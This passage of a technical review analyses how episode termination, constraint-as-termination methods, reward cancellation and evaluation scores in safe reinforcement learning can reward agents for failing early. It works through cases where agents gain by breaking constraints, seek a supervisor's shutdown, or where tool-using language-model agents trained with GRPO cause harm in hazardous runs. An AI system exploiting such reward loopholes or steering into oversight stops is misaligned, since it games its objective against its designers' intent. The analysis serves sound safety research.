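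If a violation is the only way to end an episode early, the two conditions are equivalent, and both widen the gap between the step rewards and the absorbing reward. They are not equivalent if the task also ends at a goal, because the added constant gives the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal.

In the corridor, adding 2 to the reward at every step makes waiting the best behaviour, whereas a one-time r_e of −26 makes the safe route best. A designer who can choose either change should therefore lower r_e.

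Sun and colleagues' maze avoids the problem because reaching the target doesn't end the episode, so the agent can stay there and earn 30 points per step until time runs out. A similar change would make the added constant work in the corridor. Suppose each step in the corridor earns +1, and a robot that reaches the goal stays there and earns +2 for each of the remaining 70 steps. The safe route then returns 30 + 140 = 170, compared with 100 for waiting and 5 for falling.

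### Constraints as Terminations

The ET-MDP treats a slight violation and a severe one alike. Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that this gives an agent inside the forbidden region nothing to learn from, because every action there has the same result. Their method, *Constraints as Terminations* (CaT), replaces the certain ending with a probability, δ (delta), that depends on how badly the agent breaks a constraint. The agent maximises the expected sum of

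γ(1 − δ₀) × γ(1 − δ₁) × … × γ(1 − δₜ) × rₜ

over all steps t. Each factor (1 − δ) is the chance that the stream of rewards survives that step, so a violation shrinks the reward for the current step and for all later ones. The simulation itself carries on, which lets the agent practise recovering.

For each constraint, let v be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, and let v_max be a running average of the largest excess in each recent batch of experience. The designer also sets a maximum probability, p. Then

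δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of p × min(v / v_max, 1)

Suppose a motor has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and applies 3.5, while the largest recent excess is 2. With p = 0.25, δ is 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625, so the robot keeps about 94% of the reward from that step onwards. If it exceeds the limit by the same amount for ten steps in a row, it keeps about 52% of the reward from the tenth step onwards.

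Because δ is the largest value rather than the sum, breaking several constraints at once is no worse than breaking only the most serious one. This let the researchers use more than 60 constraint terms without balancing them against each other.

The constraints fall into two groups. For *hard* constraints, which the robot should never break, p is 1. These cover collisions of the knees or body and the force with which the feet hit the ground. For *soft* constraints, such as limits on torque and joint speed, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot can explore at first. Breaking a hard constraint doesn't always cut off all future reward. If a foot exceeds its force limit by half the recent maximum excess, the formula gives a δ of only 0.5.

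The method needs only small changes to PPO. After collecting a batch of experience, the software computes δ for every step, multiplies the reward by (1 − δ), and puts δ where the algorithm expects the flag for the end of an episode. The flag was previously 0 or 1 and can now be any number between them. In effect, the learner's target becomes

target = (1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′))

The sign condition follows from this formula. If r + γV(s′) is positive, a larger δ lowers the target, and the agent learns to respect the constraint. If r + γV(s′) is negative, a larger δ raises the target toward zero, and the agent learns to break the constraint.

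In the corridor, a fall with δ = 1 would cancel the reward for the last step and everything after it, so the return for falling would rise from −5 to −4. A soft constraint could do more damage. If there were a wet patch beside the starting point where each step had a δ of 0.25, a robot that stood there until the time limit would collect −0.75, then −0.56, then −0.42 and so on. Its total would be about −3, which is better than the return for either the safe route or the stairwell.

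Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and say this loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound. They are presumably thinking of adding a constant to every reward, which works for their robot because it follows a commanded speed and has no finish line. It wouldn't work in the corridor, which does have a finish line.

The deterrent is also limited. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards after a given step add up to at most about 100 times the largest single reward. The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so it can lose at most roughly two seconds' worth of reward, whether it lightly scrapes a knee or badly damages itself.

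### Results on a four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres. They first trained it in simulation on flat ground, without any view of the terrain. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Method | Sum of rewards | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
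| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | Not applicable |
| ET-MDP | 0 | Not applicable |

N-P3O is the researchers' version of an algorithm that adds a penalty for constraint violations to the training objective. It learned poorly until they turned two of the constraints into rewards, so it and CaT were not compared under quite the same conditions. Still, CaT earned more reward with a sixteenth of the violations.

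The zero for ET-MDP comes from a re-creation of the algorithm. Chane-Sane and colleagues set δ to 1 whenever the robot broke any constraint and left the rest of CaT unchanged. This version lacked both the extra network and the negative r_e that Sun and colleagues used, and it had dozens of constraints where their tasks typically had one. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. CaT with only hard constraints also failed, which fits that explanation. The result is good evidence against ending all reward at the first violation when there are many constraints, but it is little evidence of how the original algorithm performs on simpler tasks.

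The researchers then trained policies that could sense the terrain and ran them on the real robot. When the commanded speed was a reward, the robot crossed 79.4% of the obstacles and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. These figures rose to 90.6% and 1.7% when the commanded speed was made another constraint instead.

Most of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, where success was 42.5% with the reward and 85% with the constraint. The robot trained with the reward often stood still. The researchers suspect that the one trained with the constraint risked violations more readily because standing still was itself a violation. Standing still is expected with non-negative rewards, since a robot that does so breaks no safety limit and may still collect part of its reward for tracking the speed. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the poorer view of the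 terrain when moving sideways.

### Penalties that shrink during a violation

Most rewards for legged robots include penalties, so many designers who adopt CaT will break its assumption. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions under lunar gravity. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, they warn that the factor (1 − δ) then multiplies the penalties as well as the rewards.

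Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for using too much power. The total is −2 if the robot respects its constraints. If it breaks one so badly that δ = 1, the total is 0, which is 2 points higher. The robot also avoids any later losses.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues add that the discount tends to apply when the penalty is large. Power depends on torque and joint speed, and the constraints limit both. A violent movement therefore incurs a large penalty but also breaks a constraint, which shrinks that penalty.

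A smaller penalty alone doesn't create the incentive they describe to break constraints. If a step earns 3 points and loses 1, a δ of 0.25 reduces the total from 2 to 1.5, so the violation still makes the robot worse off. Under the target formula, the robot gains from a larger δ only if r + γV(s′) is negative. That is most likely early in training, when robots such as Yang and colleagues' quadruped lose points on most steps.

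The remedy is to make every term in the reward non-negative and bounded. If ψ (psi) is a quantity the designer wants to keep low, such as power, the robot receives a reward proportional to

exp(−ψ / μ)

instead of losing points in proportion to ψ. The constant μ (mu) sets the scale. The reward is largest when ψ is zero and approaches zero as ψ grows. In the example above, with μ = 1 and a weight of 1, the penalty of 3 becomes a reward of 0.05. The step is then worth 1.05 if the robot respects its constraints and 0 if δ = 1, so breaking one no longer pays.

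This corrects the sign but doesn't address another of the researchers' complaints, that when δ = 1 the penalty disappears and the robot has no reason to prefer using a little power to using a lot. The new term has the same problem, because exp(−ψ / μ) is multiplied by zero when δ = 1.

The new terms also act as an alive bonus. With the weights in the paper, a robot that stands still earns 0.7 points per second for using no power and 0.45 for smooth movement, plus up to 0.4 for stability. Perfect tracking of the target earns 5. The incentive to stand still seems weak enough to be harmless, and reaching the target doesn't end the episode, so the robot has no reason to delay. If reaching the target did end the episode, the designer would have to check that finishing earned more than standing still.

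### Whether the ablation tests the remedy

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one policy with all their constraints, one without the soft constraints, and two that each lacked a single soft constraint. They ran each policy in 5,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the percentage of time the robot spent beyond three of the limits.

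| Limit | All constraints | No soft constraints | No speed limit | No limit on leg posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Leg posture | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |

The constraints work. Removing one led to more violations of that constraint but had much less effect on violations of the other two. The policy with all the constraints never broke a hard constraint in the 5,000 episodes.

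But all four policies used the new non-negative rewards instead of ordinary penalties, so the ablation does not test the remedy. The argument for it relies on the algebra, which is sound when the total reward is negative. No experiment in the paper shows how often a trained robot would have exploited the fault. A test of the remedy would keep the constraints fixed and train one policy with penalties and another with the exponential terms.

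The task's design partly explains the remaining violations. The robot's speed limit is 0.25 metres per second, an episode lasts 10 seconds, and the farthest targets are 2.5 metres away, so the robot must travel at the limit throughout or exceed it to reach them in time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore describe soft constraints as strong preferences, which a robot will override whenever the extra reward exceeds the reward it risks losing.

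### A scale that hides small violations

CaT can also fail when every reward is positive. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft has to move during the approach but stay almost still while it grips.

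Each constraint has a single v_max, so a large violation in one phase can leave the constraint with almost no effect in the phase where it matters most. Suppose the speed limit is tight enough for gripping, and the spacecraft exceeds it by 0.5 metres per second on approach. While gripping, it exceeds the limit by only 0.01 metres per second, but that could be enough to spoil the grip. With p = 0.25 and v_max = 0.5, δ while gripping is 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.005.

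The researchers split each such constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only around contact, each with its own v_max. They report that a single constraint failed, as they had predicted, and that the full method succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. That success also depended on changes to the rewards and arm control.

### Cancelling the reward from unsafe runs

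The ET-MDP and CaT let an agent keep the reward it earned before a violation, so they don't fix one of the faults in the driving rewards. Under the reward based on distance, a car that crashed halfway through a 1 km trip had about 500 points, while a parked car had none. The crashed car still scores higher if its reward is cut off after the crash.

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, go further and cancel the reward from the whole run. Their algorithm learns a *safety critic*, Q_c, which estimates the probability that a run will stay within its cost limit after a given action. It then trains the agent on

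adjusted reward = r × (Q_c)ᵏ

where k is a number the designer chooses. If a crash is certain, Q_c is zero from the start of the trip, so the car earns nothing on the way and ties with the parked car.

The exponent k determines how much risk the agent will accept. In one of the paper's examples, the published figures imply that a risky action is worth 200 points and a safe one 20, and the risky action breaks the constraint half the time. With k = 1, the risky action's value falls to 200 / 2 = 100, so the agent still chooses it. With k = 4, its value falls to 200 / 16 = 12.5, so the agent chooses the safe action.

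Mhamed and Gu prove that if rewards are never negative and k is infinite, the best policy is completely safe. This doesn't help when complete safety is impossible. In another example, even the safest policy breaks the constraint 30% of the time, so an infinite k makes every action worth zero. Setting k to 8 gave the balance they wanted.

The proof needs the same sign condition as CaT. If the two actions in the first example had values of −200 and −20, then setting k = 4 would raise the risky action's value to −12.5, above the safe one's. The agent would choose an action that was originally ten times worse and broke the constraint half the time. When a task has negative rewards, the algorithm adds a constant to make them all non-negative, which can make the agent loiter if the task ends at a goal.

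As a partial safeguard, the method also subtracts a penalty for cost, and this penalty grows as a run becomes less likely to stay safe. The designer must again choose the size of a penalty, because this one needs enough weight to outweigh any negative future reward that is cut off. In tests with a simulated ball on four tasks, SCPO had lower costs during training than the algorithms it was compared with, and similar final returns on most tasks.

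In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) raises the same objection to cancelling rewards, that replacing a negative reward with zero improves it. Alcaraz adds that two violations then count no worse than one, because the first has already cancelled the reward.

Alcaraz builds on an approach that avoids the sign condition by keeping violations out of the reward. The agent learns separate estimates of its future reward and its future violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. In the corridor, this rules out the fall before the agent compares any returns, and the safe route then beats waiting, with a return of −30 against −100. Counting violations can still favour a short episode. If the safe route crossed the wet patch from the earlier example,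 with three minor violations, the agent would again prefer the single violation of falling down the stairs.

### When someone else ends the episode

In the methods described so far, the training software cuts off the reward, though the designer could have let it continue. The *Termination MDP*, a model from 2022, covers tasks in which an outside observer ends the episode. If the observer's decision actually ends the task, the agent loses the later reward regardless of which flag the software sets, so it should account for the risk of being stopped when it chooses an action.

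Pronovost and colleagues, by contrast, treat their supervisor's stops as truncations. As described earlier, their lunar lander's success rate collapsed when stops counted as terminations. A likely cause is the kind of hidden penalty that Honda and colleagues calculated for collisions. If the expected future return is 100 points and γ = 0.99, a termination lowers the target by 99 points, even though the designer has set the explicit penalty for a stop to zero.

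Whether to treat a stop as a termination or a truncation depends on what the stop represents. If a supervisor takes over briefly and the task then continues, termination exaggerates the loss. But if the machine has failed for good, truncation credits the agent with rewards it could never collect.

With negative rewards, an agent would learn to seek out a stop that is marked as a termination. If a supervisor in the corridor switched the robot off whenever it reached the edge of the stairwell, the robot would walk there in four steps and, without falling, get a return of −4, compared with −30 for the safe route. If the learner instead treated the stop as a truncation and correctly estimated the edge's value, it would add the −34 the robot would still have received on its way to the goal. Walking to the edge would then be worth −38, which is worse than the safe route, so the robot would have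 no reason to seek out the supervisor.

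## Evaluation measures that a short episode cannot inflate

Marking a stop as a truncation, or cutting off reward after a violation, changes what an agent learns but not how an evaluator scores the finished policy. If test episodes differ in length, the less safe of two policies can still have the higher total reward.

### Two robots in one corridor

Suppose the corridor has a shortcut along the edge of the stairwell that takes 25 steps instead of 30. An evaluator runs two robots for 100 episodes each, with a reward of −1 per step, a cost of 1 per crash and a limit of 100 steps. Robot A takes the long way. It arrives safely at step 30 in 90 episodes and wanders until time runs out in the other 10. Robot B takes the shortcut. It falls at step 5 in 60 episodes and arrives safely at step 25 in the other 40.

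| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −37 | −13 | How much reward did the robot collect before each ending? |
| Mean return, arrivals only | −30 | −25 | How fast is the robot when it arrives? |
| Filled-in return | −37 | −70 | What would it score if crashing saved no time? |
| Safe success rate | 90% | 40% | How often does it do the job without a crash? |
| Crashes per episode | 0 | 0.6 | How likely is the next attempt to end in a crash? |
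| Crashes per 1,000 steps | 0 | about 46 | How often does it crash for the time it operates? |

B's mean return is 24 points higher. Because the reward is −1 per step, the mean return is the negative of the mean episode length, and B's episodes are short mainly because it falls. B also meets the cost limit of 1 per episode, as any policy would here. An evaluator who picked the policy with the highest return among those within the limit would therefore choose B.

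Averaging only the runs that arrive still favours B, with −25 against −30. This average excludes the runs in which the shortcut failed, so a faster but riskier route will usually score better on it.

### Filling in the missing steps

The *filled-in return* subtracts 1 from a crashed episode's return for every step left unused. A fall at step 5 then gives a return of −5 − 95 = −100, and B's mean drops to −70. Episodes that end in arrival keep their original return, because the robot saved those steps by finishing its job. The training penalty for unused steps uses the same arithmetic, but an evaluator can compute the filled-in return for any trained policy without retraining it.

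The result depends on the time limit. With a limit of L steps and the same outcomes otherwise, A scores −(27 + 0.1L) and B scores −(10 + 0.6L). B scores higher if L is below 34. At a limit of 500 steps, A scores −77 and B scores −310. Designers often choose a time limit to save computing time, but here that choice also determines how much a crash lowers the score.

Filling in also gives a crash the same score as a time-out, so a robot that always falls and a robot that never moves both score −100. As with the training penalty, an evaluator who thinks a fall is worse has to subtract something extra, and should fill in with the lowest possible reward if rewards vary from step to step.

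### Counting outcomes

The remaining rows of the table count outcomes instead of adding rewards, so they don't depend on the step cost at all.

The safe success rate, which Hao used for the robot arm, counts all failures the same way. If A had crashed in its ten failed episodes instead of running out of time, its rate would still be 90%. The rate also doesn't measure how far the agent stays from the hazard, so the results at the original pillar size didn't show that the arms trained without the potential field would fail once the pillars grew.

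Crashes per episode is the simplest measure of risk for someone about to start a run, and a crash counts the same at step 5 as at step 90. But the amount of work in an episode varies. A delivery robot with long routes will have more crashes per episode than an equally careful one with short routes, and a robot that never leaves its starting point will have none.

Dividing crashes by steps corrects for the length of the route. B crashed 60 times in 1,300 steps, or about 46 times per 1,000. Ending an episode early can't improve this figure, because it removes steps from the denominator. A robot that falls at step 5 of every episode would fall 200 times per 1,000 steps, while one that falls at step 90 would fall about 11 times. However, a policy can lower its rate by idling. If B stood still for 50 steps at the start of each episode, it would crash just as often per attempt, but its rate would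 drop from 46 to under 10.

Dividing by distance removes that loophole, since standing still adds no distance. Knox and colleagues' kilometres per collision is the inverse of the same measure. But the measure is undefined for a parked car, and a robot could lower its rate by moving back and forth over a safe stretch of floor.

A robot that completes 100 test episodes without a crash could still have a true crash rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. As policies get safer, the evaluator needs more episodes to tell them apart.

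Another option is the ratio of successes to violations, a measure associated with Recovery RL, which Hao describes as switching to a learned recovery policy wherever a violation is likely. B's ratio is 40 to 60, or 0.67. A's is 90 to 0, which has no finite value, but adding 1 to both counts gives 91. The ratio doesn't depend on episode length, but it also leaves out time-outs, so a robot with 9 arrivals, 1 crash and 90 time-outs has a ratio of 9, the same as one with 90 arrivals and 10 crashes.

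Researchers sometimes plot return against the cumulative number of violations during training, as Thomas and colleagues did. The plot shows how many accidents it took to reach a given level of performance, which matters if training happens on a real machine. It doesn't show how long training took. The vertical axis is still an ordinary return, so a corridor robot that learned to fall would still look like a success, and the fault would show only in how far the curve extended to the right.

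### Long violations and short episodes

A count of violating steps doesn't distinguish one long violation from many brief ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. Two of its paths have similar total cost, but one stays inside the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three in a row. They argue that the long stay is more dangerous. It is also less useful for learning, because brief contacts show the agent where the boundary is.

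Their measure is *Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, the evaluator computes

longest unbroken run of steps with a cost / number of steps in the episode

Training collects episodes in batches, and EMCC is the average of the highest value from each batch. Eckel and colleagues compute it separately for each third of training, because exploration is usually most dangerous at the start. They also average only the highest tenth of these batch maxima, to focus on the worst behaviour.

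Dividing by episode length is meant to account for episodes that end early. Suppose a hopping robot breaks the speed limit for 20 steps in a row and falls at step 25. Its total cost is 20, which looks safe next to a robot that speeds for 700 of 1,000 steps. In the formula, the first robot's value is 20/25 = 0.8, slightly above the other robot's 0.7 if those 700 steps are consecutive.

Eckel and colleagues tested this on Hopper with a speed limit, the only one of their tasks in which episodes could end early. In the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower average cost per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC was 0.85, against 0.76 for SAC-LB, and they concluded that SAC-LB explored more safely in that period.

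That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Part of the gap could come from batch size, because TRPO-Lag collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB collected one, so each TRPO-Lag score is the worst of ten. If episode values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both algorithms, the top tenth of the scores would average 0.99 for TRPO-Lag and 0.95 for SAC-LB. The averages also cover only three training runs. In the last third of training the order reversed, with 0.24 for TRPO-Lag and 0.90 for SAC-LB, and the trained policies had costs of 15 and 369 respectively.

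EMCC isn't enough on its own to judge safety, as Eckel and colleagues acknowledge. On the hardest version of their circle task, TRPO-Lag learned to walk straight through the forbidden zone. Its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, against a limit of 5, yet its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.19, the lowest of the five algorithms. WCSAC had an EMCC of 0.50 but a final cost of almost zero. TRPO-Lag broke the rule briefly in every episode, while WCSAC had some long violations during training but ended up safe.

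In the corridor, a fall is a single cost step that ends the episode, so the longest run of cost steps is always 1. The formula gives 1/5 = 0.2 for a fall at step 5 and 1/90, or about 0.01, for a fall at step 90. EMCC therefore mostly measures how early the robot falls, which matters little for repairs.

### Comparing safety at equal return

An evaluator can also compare violations only among policies that earn the same return. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) do this in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* for a method designed to learn without visiting unsafe states. One of their tests uses CartPole, in which the agent earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, when the cart leaves its track, or after 500 steps. They count an episode as unsafe if the pole ever tilts more than 9°.

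They recorded each method's return every 100 episodes of training, sorted the records into bins by return, and compared the share of unsafe episodes within each bin. Their method had a lower share than the alternatives in most bins, and the lowest share in almost every setting near the maximum return of 500. They present these results as curves averaged over five training runs, without giving numerical values.

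Because every CartPole step earns +1, episodes with the same return have the same length. Comparing episodes within a return bin therefore removes the advantage of a short episode. It also makes it easier to interpret *risk severity*, which Lim and colleagues report as the average number of degrees by which the pole exceeds a 7° margin over an episode. The extra steady steps in a long episode would normally lower that average, but episodes within a bin are about equally long.

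The bins below 500 are harder to interpret. An episode stops early either because the pole passed 12°, and so also 9°, or because the cart ran off its track. Running off the track doesn't count as "unsafe", so a method with few unsafe episodes at low returns may just run the cart off the track more often than it lets the pole tilt past 12°. The top bin is the most informative, since those policies all balanced the pole for nearly the whole episode and differed only in how far they let it tilt.

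Equal-return comparisons also only work when the policies' returns overlap. Robot A's episodes return −30 or −100 and robot B's return −5 or −25, so no bin contains episodes from both. And if a crash at step 30 and an arrival at step 30 both return −30, equal return doesn't mean equal performance. The method suits tasks where the return already measures the agent's performance fairly.

### SafeLife's combined score

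Some benchmarks combine performance, speed and safety in one number. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a grid world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns and then leave through an exit. Destroying the green patterns in its way does not affect the reward but counts as a side effect.

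Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, the benchmark's official page, gives the score as

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length / 1000) − 200 × side effects

Reward is the fraction of available points that the agent collected, and side effects is the fraction of existing patterns that it disrupted. A perfect agent scores close to 100. The middle term awards up to 25 points for a short episode, so an agent that failed early might gain points for failing.

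Under the standard rules, a short episode cannot inflate the score. The exit on a benchmark level stays shut until the agent has done at least half of its task. An agent that never leaves fails at step 1,000, where the length term is zero, and an agent that does nothing scores exactly 0. The project's PyPI page, *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, describes no way for the agent to die.

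The protection comes from those rules, not the formula. Weights & Biases' *Deep RL Tables*, a page of logged SafeLife experiments, includes a 50-step episode with no reward, no success and no side effects. Its score of 23.75 comes entirely from the length term, 25 × (1 − 50/1000). The page doesn't explain why the episode stopped at step 50, but a shorter time limit would have this effect. Shortening the limit to save time, or adding a hazard that kills the agent, would therefore reward early failure. Applying the length term only to successful episodes would prevent this.

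A single score also hides what an agent did. An agent that collects 80% of the reward in 400 steps and destroys 30% of the patterns scores 60 + 15 − 60 = 15. An agent that collects 20% of the reward, harms nothing and never finds the exit also scores 15.

In Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with a range of side-effect penalties all had negative scores on the pattern-building task, below the score for doing nothing. Some earned moderately high rewards and others caused few side effects, but none did both. On the easier task of removing patterns, raising the penalty past about 0.35 reduced performance before it reduced side effects. Separate figures for performance and side effects show this order, while the combined score would show only that something had got worse.

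Short episodes can make an agent look safer as well as faster. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran trained and random agents through 13,000 SafeLife episodes each and found that side effects tended to rise with episode length. An agent that acts for longer has more chances to break something. Some of the shortest episodes were easy levels, so length doesn't fully explain the pattern.

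They report the outcomes separately, which makes the trade-off visible:

| Agent | Levels passed | Share of reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million training steps | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| PPO, 30 million training steps | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Random actions | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |

A ranking by side effects alone would have put the DQN agent first among the seven agents in the study, although it passed fewer levels than an agent acting at random. PPO caused nearly as few side effects and passed most of the levels.

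SafeLife measures side effects by simulating another 1,000 steps after the agent's last step and comparing the result with a world in which the agent never acted. If the agent breaks a pattern and leaves at once, any damage that spreads afterwards still counts. Other benchmarks could copy this extra simulation, since most in safe RL stop adding up cost when the episode ends.

### Rare harm in an average

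Even when all episodes are the same length, a mean can hide rare accidents. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this in *TAP*, using language-model agents that operate software tools. The user's request is harmless, but in a small share of runs a hidden fact makes the obvious action destructive. For example, the action might delete files someone still needs. The agent can check first, but each check slightly lowers its reward, as each step does in the corridor.

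Suppose an agent that checks first earns 0.8 points, while an agent that acts directly earns 1 point in 90% of runs and causes harm in the other 10%, earning −0.5. Acting directly averages 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so an evaluator who looked only at the mean would prefer the agent that causes harm.

Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 such tasks in which the hazard is present in about 12% of runs. They trained three open models with their own method, TAP, and with GRPO, a common method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. The table gives the share of hazardous runs that ended in harm and, in brackets, the share of safe runs in which the agent completed the task.

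| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% (96.7%) | 99.7% (99.7%) | 66.5% (99.0%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% (88.2%) | 99.3% (98.9%) | 81.6% (94.1%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% (95.9%) | 99.0% (99.5%) | 56.9% (94.8%) |

GRPO made every model better at the task and more harmful when a hazard was present. For Qwen3-8B, the change would be hard to notice in an average over all runs, where harm rose from roughly 11% to roughly 12%. Reporting harm separately for the hazardous runs shows that the agent had almost entirely stopped avoiding the hazard. The risk of an accident also grows with repeated runs. If a hazard appears in 10% of runs and the agent never checks for it, the chance of at least one accident in 16 runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

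A larger penalty for harm did not solve the problem. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. With every negative reward multiplied by eight, the three models still caused harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous runs.

TAP replaces the mean with a quantity that gives bad outcomes extra weight:

(1 / β) × ln(average of e^(βr))

Here r is the reward of a run and β is a negative number, −2 in the experiments. The formula gives a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed reward that a cautious user would value as highly as the gamble. In the example above, checking first has a higher certainty equivalent (0.8) than acting directly (about 0.47). In training, TAP also rescales the rewards within each group before applying the formula. Without this step, the caution fades as the attempts become more alike, and Gemma's harm rate rose to 99.6%.

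TAP reduced harm for all three models, but only slightly for OLMo. Even in the best result on SafeTask, harm still occurred in more than half of the hazardous runs. TAP did better on a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, where Qwen3-8B's harm rate fell from 31% before training to zero. After GRPO, the model's harm rate on that benchmark was 86%.

The certainty equivalent is only as reliable as the rewards used to compute it. In the corridor, the worst outcome by raw return is A's time-out at −100, while B's falls are its best episodes at −5. With β = −2, A's certainty equivalent is about −99 and B's is about −25, so giving more weight to bad outcomes makes B look even better. After the crashed episodes are filled in, A leads only narrowly, at −98.8 to B's −99.7, because a single fall now counts no worse than a single time-out. The evaluator has to decide how bad a crash is before choosing how much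 weight to give the worst cases.

### What to report

No single measure here is free of loopholes, but readers can work out most of them for themselves if a paper reports the following.

- **Termination rules.** List every event that ends an episode, which ones count as violations, the time limit, and whether the final step's reward and cost are included.
- **Reward range.** Give the lowest and highest reward per step, along with any one-time bonus or penalty. If ordinary steps can earn less than zero, an early ending may raise the return.
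- **Episode lengths.** Give them separately for successes, violations and time-outs. A mean length of 13 steps for robot B hides the fact that its falls took 5 steps and its arrivals 25.
- **Return and violations side by side.** Give both for every policy, with the number of test episodes and total steps, so that readers can calculate rates per episode and per step.
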